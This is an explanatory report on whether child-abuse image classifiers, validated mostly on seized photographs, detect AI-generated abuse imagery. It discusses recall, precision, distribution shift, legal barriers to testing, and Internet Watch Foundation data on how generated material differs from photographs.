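# Do Child-Abuse Image Classifiers Validated on Seized Photographs Work on AI-Generated Imagery?

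## What the classifiers do and why testing them is hard

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Online platforms and police forces handle too many files for people to look at each one, so they use classifiers, software that flags likely CSAM for a person to review. Developers have mostly trained and tested classifiers on seized photographs, meaning real abuse photographs that police, hotlines and reporting centres hold. Since about 2023, those organisations have also received growing amounts of AI-generated CSAM, which is material that a generative model made wholly or in part, including altered photographs of real children. If a classifier finds nine in ten of the abuse images in a police test set, that result alone does not show how many generated images it would find, and the law allows very few people to run that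 test.

AI-generated CSAM includes both wholly synthetic images and camera images edited with AI tools. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that some researchers separate the two. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting centre for suspected CSAM, makes the same distinction in its briefing *Generative AI CSAM*. The distinction matters for testing because a single figure for "AI-generated CSAM" averages over edited photographs, which may keep much of what a camera recorded, and wholly synthetic images, which keep none of it.

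NCMEC is one of the few bodies that hold such material. Police forces also hold it, and the technology company Roke supplies law enforcement with a classifier named after the UK's Child Abuse Image Database. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline, assesses images that the public reports and also searches for them itself. Generated images were only about 1% of the abuse images it acted on in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. However, its count of generated images for the first half of 2026 already exceeds the total for all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

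### Three kinds of tool

In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, objects to the common habit of speaking of "CSAM detection" as one technology. This section distinguishes three tools, because evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

Hash matching finds copies of images already identified as CSAM. An analyst confirms that an image is CSAM and computes its hash, a short string derived from the file. Platforms then compute the hash of each upload and check it against a list of these known hashes. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* describes two versions. Cryptographic hashes match only when two files are identical. Perceptual hashes are similar for images that look similar, so they can also find resized copies.

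A newly generated image has no hash on file until an analyst has assessed and listed it. The same is true of a new photograph, but a generative model can produce any number of new images, each without an earlier copy to match. The IWF adds realistic generated images to its Hash List just as it adds photographs, and matching can then find later copies. Until an image is listed, some other tool has to detect it. NCMEC cites Google's estimate that about 90% of the imagery the company reports is already known. That figure is weak evidence of how much new material is in circulation, because it covers only what Google found and reported, and hash matching finds known images far more easily than any method finds new ones.

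Content classifiers are used to detect new images, which nobody has assessed before. Developers train a neural network on many labelled examples until it gives target images high scores and other images low ones. The network can then score any image. Thorn, a US non-profit that builds such tools, reports in *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) that it trained its image models on confirmed CSAM from partners including NCMEC. Its classifier has labelled 6.7 million files as potential CSAM, and its hash-matching tool has matched almost 11 million. A classifier's flag is a prediction until a person checks it, whereas a hash match points to an image that somebody has already assessed.

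Some systems use separate models to recognise sexually explicit images and to estimate age. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, worked with the Polish hotline Dyżurnet on a model for the first task, which they intend to pair with an age estimator. Such a pair can correctly flag an image as CSAM only if both models are right. If each detects 95% of what it should and their errors are independent, the pair detects about 90%. A change in the images that makes either model less accurate could therefore make the whole system less accurate.

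A content classifier's task does not depend on how an image was made, so in principle it can flag a generated image as readily as a photograph. Ars Technica (2024) reported that Thorn's product was not then designed to flag AI-generated CSAM. That report describes the developers' aim two years ago, not the product's measured performance. A classifier may well catch images that its developers never had in mind.

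Synthetic-image detectors, by contrast, score how likely an image is to be AI-generated, whatever it shows. A detector is correct if it gives a generated landscape a high score and a real abuse photograph a low one. These scores are useful to investigators, who must establish with each new image whether a child is in danger now or whether the image is AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reported. But a detector's accuracy at this task does not measure how many abuse images a content classifier would find.

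### Recall, false positives and precision

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an image counts as flagged. That cut-off is the threshold. Once it is in place, three proportions describe the results:

- **Recall** is the share of true target images that the classifier flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of non-target images that it wrongly flags.
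- **Precision** is the share of flagged images that really are targets.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, defines all three the same way in the glossary to its 2026 advice on detection technology. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but can't reduce either. Google teaches in its introductory machine-learning course that the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a program that flags every image has perfect recall.

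Precision also depends on how common the target is. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence of CSAM among the images, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1 in 100,000 images on a platform is CSAM, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 will be wrong about more than 99% of the images it flags. Among 10 million uploads, 100 are CSAM, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 images. Its precision is therefore 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%.

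In this example, about one in 112 flagged images is CSAM, compared with one in 100,000 images overall. The classifier therefore makes CSAM much easier for reviewers to find, but most of its flags are false, so each needs review before anyone acts on it.

The same classifier looks quite different in a typical test. The main test set of Gutfeter and colleagues has 7,688 images, of which 4,918 are sexually explicit. (That was the target in their experiments; the age estimate comes separately.) Here is the imaginary classifier from the example, with its recall and false-positive rate unchanged, on a set of that mix and on the platform:

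| | Test set of that mix | 10 million uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Target images | 4,918 | 100 |
| Other images | 2,770 | 9,999,900 |
| Correct flags | about 4,426 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | about 3 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all images that a classifier sorts correctly, is no better a guide. On the platform, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.999% accurate.

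The same reasoning applies beyond images. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) applies it to classifiers that look for offenders' accounts, because the rarer the target, the lower both error rates must be to reach a given precision. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) uses it to object to mass screening in general, and mentions the European Commission's proposal on scanning messages for CSAM as another case.

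Low prevalence also makes a loss of recall hard to notice, which bears more directly on generated images. Suppose that recall on the platform fell from 0.90 to 0.50 because the CSAM there had changed. Correct flags would drop from 90 to 50, and total flags from about 10,090 to about 10,050, a change of 0.4% that nobody watching the volume of flags would notice. Reviewers would confirm fewer cases, but that would also happen if less CSAM had been uploaded. The platform's own records don't show which images the classifier missed, so detecting a loss of recall requires running the classifier on images whose correct labels are already known.

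Even then, an overall score can hide poor detection of generated images if the test set contains few of them. If 1% of the target images are generated, a classifier that finds 90% of the photographs and none of the generated images still finds 89.1% of all target images. The failure would be visible only if results for generated images were reported separately.

### When the images change

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on prevalence, but they are averages over particular images, so they can change when the images do. Distribution shift is any difference between the images developers used to build or test a classifier and the images it processes in use. If the classifier scores the new images lower, recall falls even though the software has not changed.

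This happens among photographs too. University of Bristol researchers found that existing CSAM detection tools often do worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*. Real archives can also be very unbalanced. Gutfeter and colleagues report that, of the people annotators marked in the Dyżurnet collection's images, 45% were girls and 3% were boys. A classifier could do badly on boys in such a collection without lowering its average score much.

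Generated images are a newer source of shift, and classifiers might score them lower than seized photographs, about the same, or higher. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that IWF analysts find many of these images visually indistinguishable from photographic CSAM. This makes it plausible that recall differs only slightly between the two, but doesn't establish it, because a network's score can depend on image features that no human viewer would notice.

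Research on synthetic-image detectors, which anyone may test, suggests how a change of image generator causes errors. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares the problem to malware detection, where new families of malware appear after a classifier is deployed. It tests five detectors trained on artwork from older generators on images from a newer one. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) traces many of the resulting errors to the detector's threshold. Fake images from unfamiliar generators get different scores from the fakes in the training data, so the old threshold no longer fits. Recalibrating it improved detection considerably without changing the underlying network.

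If something similar holds for content classifiers, lowering the threshold might easily recover part of any lost recall. But it would also produce more wrong flags, which already make up most of the output at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. Choosing the new threshold well would normally require labelled examples of the new images, and almost nobody is allowed to have AI-generated CSAM.

### Why there is no public benchmark

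CSAM classifiers cannot have a public benchmark, a shared set of labelled images on which every developer reports a score, because possessing the target images is a crime for almost everyone, with narrow exceptions that differ between countries. Such benchmarks are routine in most of machine learning, and synthetic-image detectors have several. Where the law also covers realistic generated images, as in the UK, researchers cannot avoid the problem by generating their own test images.

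Gutfeter and colleagues worked under these rules. Their models ran on an isolated server at the hotline's parent institute, and the researchers received only aggregated results. They could preview the legal images but not the illegal ones, so when the classifier got an illegal image wrong, they could not look at it to find out why. They also had to assume that some of the labels were mistaken.

The obstacle affects estimates of recall more than estimates of the false-positive rate. Estimating false positives takes mostly lawful images. For half of the flags in the platform example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 330,000 harmless images without a single wrong flag. That test would be laborious but legal. Recall needs far fewer images, since about 400 independent ones are enough to estimate a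 recall near 0.90 to within three percentage points. The IWF assesses many times that number of generated images a year, although not all of them are independent, because some creators produce large sets that depict the same child. Testing recall is therefore limited much more by a lack of permission than by a lack of images.

Regulators have met the same difficulty. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026; "CSEA" stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse) reports that the UK's National Crime Agency said independent tests should cover real, synthetic and partly synthetic images, as well as images whose origin nobody can determine. The agency also asked who could lawfully supply, check and store these images. Ofcom did not recommend independent performance testing, partly to limit cost and complexity. Developers who want accreditation would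 instead submit their own evidence for an audit.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), the draft of the standards for that audit, requires an evaluation against the false-positive rate "and other appropriate performance metrics", but does not name recall. Test data must be representative of the harm and, where relevant, diverse enough to show whether a tool generalises to data not used in its development. A tool needs at least 80 out of 100 points on performance metrics, but the points grade how robust and complete the developer's evidence is, so a score of 80 does not mean 80% recall. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) followed in September. Ofcom had considered making every developer use the same named test set, but said in Annex 7 that it would still have no straightforward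 way to know whether a developer had run the test honestly.

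## What validation on seized photographs has shown

An auditor who receives a developer's own test results, as Ofcom proposes, has little published work to compare them with. Researchers have tested classifiers on images from a Polish hotline and from the police in Brazil and Spain, and developers have disclosed a few figures. The detailed studies, published between 2018 and 2024, give no separate results for generated images, but they show what influences these classifiers' output and how much a good score depends on the archive the images came from.

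### How the classifiers reach a decision

The most direct design is a single network trained on labelled abuse images. Because such images are hard to obtain, developers start with a network that can already classify other pictures, replace its final layer with one for the new categories, and continue training on the abuse archive. Vitorino, Avila and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography*, training networks first on problems for which they could lawfully collect many examples and then on abuse images.

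No one specifies which features such a network should use, so its decision can rest on anything in the picture that tended to accompany the label during training, including the room. An early version of the network that Gutfeter and colleagues built for the Polish hotline wrongly flagged everyday photographs of people eating and of rooms with a bed. The researchers could look at these mistakes because the photographs came from COCO, a public collection. After they added COCO and other images to the training data, the share of COCO test images wrongly flagged fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. If the 10 million uploads in the earlier example resembled COCO, the network would still wrongly flag about 80,000 of them.

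Other systems combine a score for sexual content with an estimate of age. Macedo Neto (2019), in *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces*, describes one that he built with the Brazilian Federal Police. OpenNSFW, a free network that Yahoo trained on adult content, first scores the whole image. If the score is below 0.3, the system reports no CSAM. Otherwise it detects faces, straightens each one using the position of the eyes, and estimates the person's age with another network. It flags the image if at least one face looks like a child's. The system can therefore flag an image in which the explicit content and the young face belong to different people.

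Developers can build both parts of such a system from lawful data, and an investigator can see the estimated age behind each flag. Thorn argues against the approach because adult pornography "differs drastically" from CSAM. An experiment by Gutfeter and colleagues supports Thorn's argument. When they trained their network only on adult pornography and COCO, its accuracy on the hotline's images fell from 89.57% to 70.99%. Labelling every image explicit would have been 64% accurate. Part of the drop may be due to differing definitions, since many frames in the pornography collection were not explicit by the hotline's standard.

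OpenNSFW did better on the Brazilian images, finding 95% of the explicit ones, even though Yahoo had trained it on adult material too. But Macedo Neto's figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the other images, so its success was partly due to the low threshold.

Region-based models first locate people or body parts and then classify them. Gutfeter and colleagues tested a version in which a detector draws a box around each person, the classifier scores each box, and the most serious result becomes the image's label. Its accuracy was 89.27%, against 90.17% for the same classifier on whole images. With boxes drawn by the hotline's analysts, accuracy rose only to 89.82%, so people the detector missed cannot explain the whole difference. The classifier may have been using the surroundings in whole images. It may also have done worse on cropped people because it was trained on whole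 images.

The same team built a detector for private body parts, which relies on much narrower evidence. Analysts had marked such parts in 9% of the images that were not sexually explicit, but in none of the images that made up 12% of the most serious category. The team concluded that the detector could not serve as a classifier on its own. They still recommend adding detectors to a classifier, because locating a person or body part makes a decision easier to interpret when nobody on the research team may look at the image. But each added detector is another place where an unfamiliar image texture could change the result.

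### What the studies measured

*Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) tested OpenNSFW on 6,000 images from an adult pornography database, half of them pornographic. Despite its title, the study used no CSAM. The researchers, at the University of León in Spain, mainly wanted to find out which computers ran the classifier fastest. The table shows their result beside those of the two detailed studies on real archives.

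| Study | Test images | Task | Did the classifier train on the same archive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutfeter and colleagues | 7,688 from the Polish hotline | Sexually explicit or not | Yes, with repeated splits that kept about 20% for testing | Accuracy 90.17% |
| Macedo Neto | 2,138 from the Brazilian Federal Police, 836 of them CSAM | CSAM or not | No | Accuracy 79.84%, recall 63.64% |
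| Al-Nabki and colleagues | 6,000 from an adult pornography database | Pornographic or not | No | Accuracy 74% |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the systems, because their tasks differed. The Polish network only had to recognise explicit content, whereas the Brazilian system also had to judge age. The test images also differed in difficulty. Of the 2,770 Polish images that were not explicit, 1,206 contained nudity or mild erotic content, because people had reported most of them to the hotline as suspicious. Such images are easier to mistake for explicit ones than holiday photographs are.

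Several teams have tested OpenNSFW on different collections, and their results show how much the test images matter. Its accuracy at recognising explicit content was 74% in León and 86% on the Brazilian police images. On images from the Spanish police it exceeded 87%, according to *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022). The teams may have used different thresholds and definitions, but any one of these figures would have poorly predicted at least one of the others. *Seeing without Looking* also cites a harder Spanish test that included adult pornography, in which OpenNSFW combined with an age estimator detected CSAM with just over 83% accuracy. Earlier, Vitorino (2016) reached up to 87% when separating abuse images from adult pornography, in *Child Pornography Image Detection Through Deep Learning Techniques*.

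In the Polish study, Gutfeter and colleagues' network assigns each image to the most probable of three categories, two of which are explicit. It correctly classified 73% of the images in the more serious explicit category and 81% of those in the other explicit category. These percentages count an image placed in the wrong explicit category as an error, although the system would still have flagged it. The researchers give no recall for explicit images as a whole and no results at other thresholds, so a platform that wanted fewer false positives could not tell how much recall it would lose.

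The Brazilian results are more complete. *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection* (Macedo, Costa and dos Santos, 2018) introduced a test set, created with the federal police, so that researchers could compare methods. Macedo Neto's dissertation breaks down the results. His system found 532 of the 836 abuse images and wrongly flagged about 127 of the 1,302 other images, a false-positive rate of 9.8%. At that rate, 10 million uploads would produce nearly a million wrong flags, although the test set contained a much higher proportion of adult pornography and pictures of children than most platforms would.

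Macedo Neto ran NuDetective, an older police tool that detects skin colour, on the same images. It flagged 83% of the CSAM, the highest recall of any tool in the comparison, but also about 59% of the other images.

Macedo Neto's own system missed abuse images mostly because it failed to detect the child. OpenNSFW found 95% of the explicit images, but the face detector and age estimator together recognised a child in only 72% of the images that contained one. No child's face is visible in 172 of the 836 abuse images, so even with perfect components, a system that flags an image only when it finds a child's face could have reached a recall of only about 79%.

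That ceiling depends on the archive as well as the software, since another archive might contain more or fewer visible faces. The definition of a child also depends on the archive. The benchmark counts people up to about 13 as children and everyone in its 15–20 age group as adults. In 108 explicit images, the youngest person is in that group. The published recall of 64% therefore doesn't cover older teenagers, whose age is hardest to judge and whom Brazilian law also protects.

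Laranjeira and colleagues later analysed the benchmark without viewing its images. A police officer ran software that estimated ages and skin tones and recognised scenes and objects, and the researchers received only aggregated statistics. Most of the children were light-skinned, and most were girls. Residential rooms and teddy bears were more common in the CSAM than in the other images. A network trained on such an archive could learn to treat a child's bedroom as evidence of CSAM, which would help on similar photographs but might fail elsewhere.

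The most frequently reported victims of sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls aged 8 to 14, but police experts told the researchers that most of the material seized in the country appears to come from abroad. A classifier could therefore do well on average but poorly on images of Brazilian victims, just as it could on the few boys in the Polish archive. Laranjeira and colleagues want results for each subgroup. They suggest using automatic labels to produce them, because annotating every image by hand would take officers too long.

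Access to abuse images has remained difficult for newer studies. The Spanish police provided 5,000 for one project, but *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) notes that the collection is not available for general use. Coelho, Ribeiro and Macedo (2025), in *Minimizing risk through minimizing model-data interaction*, propose more deliberate use of "proxy tasks", lawful substitutes on which a model can train without using CSAM. They trained a model to recognise indoor scenes and reported promising results on a real abuse archive. This tested only one of the clues a classifier might use to detect CSAM.

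*Computer vision-based CSAM screening* goes further in avoiding illegal images by using no CSAM in its evaluation. Its pipeline combines three visual signals, one of which is the presence of a face. Without CSAM to test on, the researchers could measure processing speed and false positives but not recall.

### What developers disclose

The European Commission's impact assessment for its proposed regulation on child sexual abuse reports that Thorn's classifier finds 80% of the CSAM in the test data at a setting that gives 99.9% precision. *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, a guide by the children's rights organisation CRIN, notes that these figures appear to come from Thorn's own tests. The Commission gave no false-positive rate for this classifier or the other tools it mentioned.

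Without either the false-positive rate or the share of CSAM in the test data, nobody can work out how precise the classifier would be on a real platform. If half of Thorn's test images were CSAM, the false-positive rate would be about 0.08%. At that rate, among 10 million uploads with 100 abuse images, the classifier would make 80 correct flags and about 8,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 1%. Keeping 99.9% precision there would require a false-positive rate of about 8 in a billion.

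CRIN also quotes a European Parliament assessment that assumes a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of all messages, or about a million a day on a service that carries 1 billion. By contrast, a precision of 99.9% means that 0.1% of flagged messages are flagged wrongly. With the 8,000 correct flags a day that the assessment assumes, there would be only eight wrong flags.

The Commission published its proposal in 2022, before hotlines were receiving much AI-generated CSAM, so the 80% recall figure is evidence about photographs. Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025) lists AI-generated CSAM among the new threats that Thorn develops technology to address. Neither that article nor Thorn's later introduction to Safer Predict gives an accuracy figure for generated images or a current one for photographs.

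Thorn describes a success on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where one flag from the classifier led to the discovery of 2,000 previously unknown abuse images. After an investigation, the police rescued a child. This is good evidence that the classifier can be valuable to investigators, but not that its recall is high, because nobody knows how many abuse images on Flickr it missed.

### When training and test images overlap

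A recall figure can also be too high if photographs from the same series are in both the training and test sets. Abuse photographs often come in series that show the same child in the same place, so the classifier can succeed on the test set by recognising that child, room or camera, which it can't do with a new victim.

Splitting the images at random does little to keep photographs from the same series from ending up in both the training and test sets. Suppose a developer sets aside 20% of an archive for testing, and one of the test images belongs to a series of five. The chance that the other four are also in the test set is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. In the remaining 99.84% of cases, the network has trained on at least one photograph from the same series.

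The effect on recall depends on how common such images are. Let $q$ be the share of target images in the test set that have a relative in the training set, $r_s$ the recall on those, and $r_n$ the recall on images that are new in every respect. The test then gives

$$r = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_n.$$

If half of the test images are related to images in the training set, and the classifier finds 96% of those but only 80% of the others, its measured recall is 88%. For a case with no related images in the training set, its recall would be 80%.

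Macedo Neto's tests suggest that the overlap could be large in police archives. LED, a Brazilian police tool that searches for files known from earlier cases, found 59% of the CSAM in the benchmark. A classifier trained on the same case files could detect many of those images by memorization. His own system did not have this advantage because none of its parts had trained on CSAM.

Gutfeter and colleagues used a preliminary version of their network to find images with very similar features and remove near duplicates, which often showed the same people in different clothes or came from one sequence. They then balanced the training and test sets by category, age and sex. They do not describe keeping all images of each victim in the same set, and photographs of the same child can differ enough that a search for near duplicates misses them. Their accuracy of 90% may therefore be somewhat too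 high for new victims, though we cannot tell by how much from the published results. Assigning all images of a victim or series to one set would avoid the problem, if the archive records which images belong together.

Overlap can also distort the recall gap, which is recall on seized photographs minus recall on AI-generated CSAM at the same threshold. If the classifier with a measured recall of 88% finds 80% of both new photographs and generated images, the test would show a gap of eight percentage points, all of it due to familiar victims and series. Altered photographs could cause the opposite error. If the original photograph of a child is in the training set, the classifier may recognise what remains of it, and recall on that part of the generated material would be too high. An evaluator would have to check both sets of test images for known victims before comparing them.

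## What hotlines record about generated imagery

Comparing a classifier's recall on photographs with its recall on generated images requires knowing what each group contains and how the images were sorted. The most detailed public record comes from the IWF, whose staff look at every file before counting it.

### From visible flaws to ordinary-looking images

The IWF began monitoring AI-generated CSAM in early 2023. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says the early images had a glossy, airbrushed look and uniform lighting, and usually showed one child in a stiff pose. By 2025, minor blurring was the only irregularity analysts noticed. Many images still looked glossy, but others were grainy and poorly lit, like the real photographs analysts see daily. Videos changed later and faster. In mid-2024 they flickered and jerked. A year later realistic motion was common, although background figures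 in crowded scenes could still have distorted eyes or limbs.

UK law treats a generated image that could pass for a photograph as if it were one, and puts cartoons and other unrealistic images in a separate class. The IWF sorts images into these classes, so its counts give a rough measure of realism. In 2024, 92% of the illegal AI-generated items it recorded (7,063 of 7,644) were realistic, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. In 2025 the share was 99%. Some of that rise may be due to where analysts looked. Analysts also usually knew an item's source when they judged it, so these figures can't replace a blind test of whether people can tell generated images from photographs.

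Generated images are changing so quickly that any test set of them needs a date. A classifier's recall on the airbrushed images of 2023 would be weak evidence of its recall on the grainy ones of 2025, which could be higher or lower.

### What the counts cover

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated items from 491 reports as realistic child sexual abuse, of which 4,586 were images and 3,443 were videos. *'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026) reported the total as a 14% increase on 2024, which combines a rise in videos from 13 to 3,443 with a fall in images of about a third, from roughly 7,050. Analysts told the IWF that creators seemed to be switching from still images to video, though the IWF keeps no record of this.

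Still images have since become more common again. The IWF counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, The Free Press Journal reported, which is about 2.75 times the monthly rate of 2025. The 2025 rate is based on the 4,586 still images counted that year, not the total of 8,029, which includes videos.

These numbers count files, which are not all independent of one another. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that changing one pixel gives an image a new hash, so slightly different versions of a picture count separately. But a grid of many small pictures counts as one image, and a video counts once whether it lasts seconds or more than an hour. A random sample of the 4,586 images would probably include some near copies.

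The counts also depend on where the IWF looks. Desmarais notes that its analysts can't go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces. In 2025 the IWF also assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds material collected by police. If analysts spent more time on forums devoted to AI imagery, the AI count would rise even if nobody had produced any more of it. The count is therefore a poor guide to prevalence, which an evaluator would need to predict how many generated images will appear on a platform. It is more useful as a description of the material the IWF could use in a test.

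Classifiers should be tested separately on videos. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, generated material made up 3,443 of the 63,682 illegal videos in 2025, or 5.4%, a much larger share than among images. The Polish and Brazilian studies both used still images, so they provide little evidence of how well classifiers work on generated videos.

### How the mix differs from other material

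UK sentencing guidelines divide illegal images into three categories, from A (the most severe) to C (the least). The table compares AI-generated and other material in 2025. The Category B figures for images and the Category C figure for AI videos were calculated by subtraction.

| IWF assessments, 2025 | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 23% | 13% | 64% |
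| Other images | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| AI-generated videos | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Other videos | 43% | – | – |

The IWF emphasises that AI-generated material is more extreme, and among videos the difference is large. But the most and least severe categories are both more common among AI-generated images than among other images, and Category B is much rarer.

The IWF's annual summary gives different figures. It compares 65% of AI videos in Category A with 46% of non-AI "images", and 33% of AI images with 23% of non-AI "videos". The words "images" and "videos" appear to have been swapped for the non-AI groups, because each sentence as written compares one medium with the other. Even with the words swapped back, the figure for non-AI videos is 46% in the summary and 43% in the table.

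The likely explanation is that the summary covers 2024 and 2025 together. The IWF's other figures make it possible to check this. In 2025 there were about 28,100 Category A videos, made up of 2,233 AI-generated ones and 43% of the other 60,239. The IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity* gives growth of 29% for Category A and 50% for all videos, which implies about 21,800 Category A videos out of 42,500 in 2024. Without the AI-generated videos, the two-year share comes to about 46%. (This calculation treats 29% as growth within Category A. The IWF describes it as a share of the previous year's total for all categories, but then the three categories' figures would have to add up to 50%, and they add up to 257%.)

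If the 33% for AI images is also a two-year share, then about 40% of the AI images in 2024 were in Category A, compared with 23% in 2025. The mix of AI images would then have changed more in one year than it differed from the mix of other images in 2025. The comparison group changed too, with Category C rising from 29% of all illegal images in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The IWF's *Severity of Images*, which reports those figures, notes that very large sets of similar photographs can influence the data. An evaluator therefore can't treat either column of percentages as fixed.

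The difference by sex has been steadier. In 2025, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images for which the IWF recorded sex. The 2024 figure was 98% or 99%, depending on the IWF publication. Across all illegal images, 77% of the children were girls, according to the IWF's *Sex of Children*. A random sample of 400 AI-generated images would therefore include about 12 of boys, too few to measure a classifier's recall on images of boys.

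Generated images also tend to show younger children. According to the IWF's *Ages of Children Identified*, the largest age group is 7 to 10 in generated images, at 44%, and 11 to 13 in the whole collection. The IWF suggests that the physical signs of early puberty may be harder for image generators to reproduce. Large sets that show one child could also affect the figures.

This difference in age could make a classifier look better on generated images than it is. Older teenagers are the hardest to recognise as children, so a set with younger children might raise recall and hide a drop caused by the images' appearance. The IWF does not record age or sex for videos, so the same comparison is not possible for them.

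### Altered photographs, known victims and invented scenes

Some AI-generated CSAM is made by altering a photograph, either a lawful picture of a child or an existing abuse photograph. Altered abuse photographs are the generated material most similar to the images in police archives, and they may keep most of the original scene. An altered family snapshot keeps a real face and perhaps a real room, but the sexual content is new.

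Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. About 21% of these reports involved altered or manipulated content, according to the IWF. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that children believed somebody had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, The Free Press Journal reported.

The first AI-generated abuse videos the IWF saw, in early 2024, were also alterations. A known victim's face replaced a woman's in adult pornography, so most of each frame still showed an adult. A system with a separate age estimator might flag such a frame easily, but a network that learned to distinguish abuse images from adult pornography by bodies and surroundings might not.

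Other images show a known victim in a scene that never took place. The archive may contain hundreds of photographs of the same child. If a classifier was trained on some of them, its recall on the generated images would be a poor guide to its recall on images of invented children.

Wholly generated images of children who do not exist are the furthest from seized photographs in origin, but they may still look very similar because generators are trained on photographs.

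These groups overlap. An image of a known victim may be altered or wholly generated, and one picture can combine parts of several others. The IWF's published tables break AI-generated material down by severity, age and sex but not by type, so they can't show how much each type would contribute to a classifier's overall recall.

### How an image gets its label

A test that compares photographs with generated images depends on provenance labels, which record whether each image was photographed, generated or altered. According to the IWF, analysts record material as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. The source might be a forum where people share AI images, and the metadata stored in a file sometimes names the software that made it. An image without either kind of evidence goes into the same group as photographs, however it was made. The IWF warned in its 2024 figures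 that analysts would increasingly mistake AI imagery for real imagery.

Accounts of the rule differ. Desmarais reports that IWF researchers also label material as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or the victim identifies it as AI. In the foreword to *Harm without limits*, the IWF's chief executive adds that analysts can often recognise some images as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never happened.

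These details affect a test because each kind of evidence selects different images. A label based on the source can apply to any image posted as AI, however realistic it is. Labels based on visible mistakes favour less convincing images, and those based on recognising the victim favour children already in the archive. Convincing images of unfamiliar children from sources that do not mention AI are the most likely to go unlabelled, and a classifier's performance on them is also the hardest to predict.

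AI images mislabelled as photographs probably have little effect on measured recall for photographs. If the IWF had missed as many AI images as it labelled in 2025, the missed images would make up only about 1% of the roughly 445,000 recorded as non-AI. The labelled AI group, however, would lack half of the AI images, perhaps the more convincing half. The effect on recall for photographs would be larger in a test that used only recent photographs from the open web, where generated images could be a larger share.

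Analysts could also mislabel real photographs as AI-generated. Offenders may claim that real evidence of abuse is AI-generated, a tactic the IWF discusses as the "deepfake defence". If an offender posted a photograph with that false claim, an analyst who relied on the source could put it in the AI group.

### Whether detectors can repair the labels

One remedy would be to run a synthetic-image detector on the photograph group and relabel whatever it flags, which would work well if detectors could recognise images from any generator. To test this, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, trained a standard image network on everyday photographs and Stable Diffusion images, then tested it on images from five other generators.

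| Generator of the test images | Accuracy | AI images recognised as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (used in training) | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GLIDE | 73.6% | 47% |
| Midjourney | 66.0% | 32% |
| VQDM | 57.2% | 15% |
| BigGAN | 56.0% | 12% |
| StyleGAN3 (faces only) | 45.3% | 0% |

Nearly all the errors were AI images that the network labelled as photographs. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of the photographs in each test. On StyleGAN3 it labelled every image a photograph, so its 45% accuracy is the share of photographs in that test set. A second network with a different design did no better overall, with accuracies between 48% and 65% on the unfamiliar generators.

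These error rates would be disappointing if hotlines used the detector to label images. Suppose again that the IWF's photograph group for 2025 contained 4,586 unlabelled AI images, and that the detector performed as it did on Midjourney images. It would find about 1,480 of the 4,586 and miss about 3,100. It would also flag about 1,250 real photographs as AI-generated, so nearly half of its "AI" labels would be wrong. The actual error rates could be higher or lower, because abuse photographs differ from the everyday pictures in the experiment.

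Yumlembam and colleagues tried to limit such errors by allowing the system to give no answer. They combined several measures of the network's uncertainty about an image and rejected its decision when the combined score exceeded a threshold set using Stable Diffusion images. On the unfamiliar generators, this removed about 70% of the wrong decisions about AI images on average, but also most of the right ones. Of 6,000 Midjourney images, the system would correctly label only about 50 as AI and wrongly label about 510 as photographs. It would give no answer for the remaining 5,440 (roughly) or for about a third of the real photographs.

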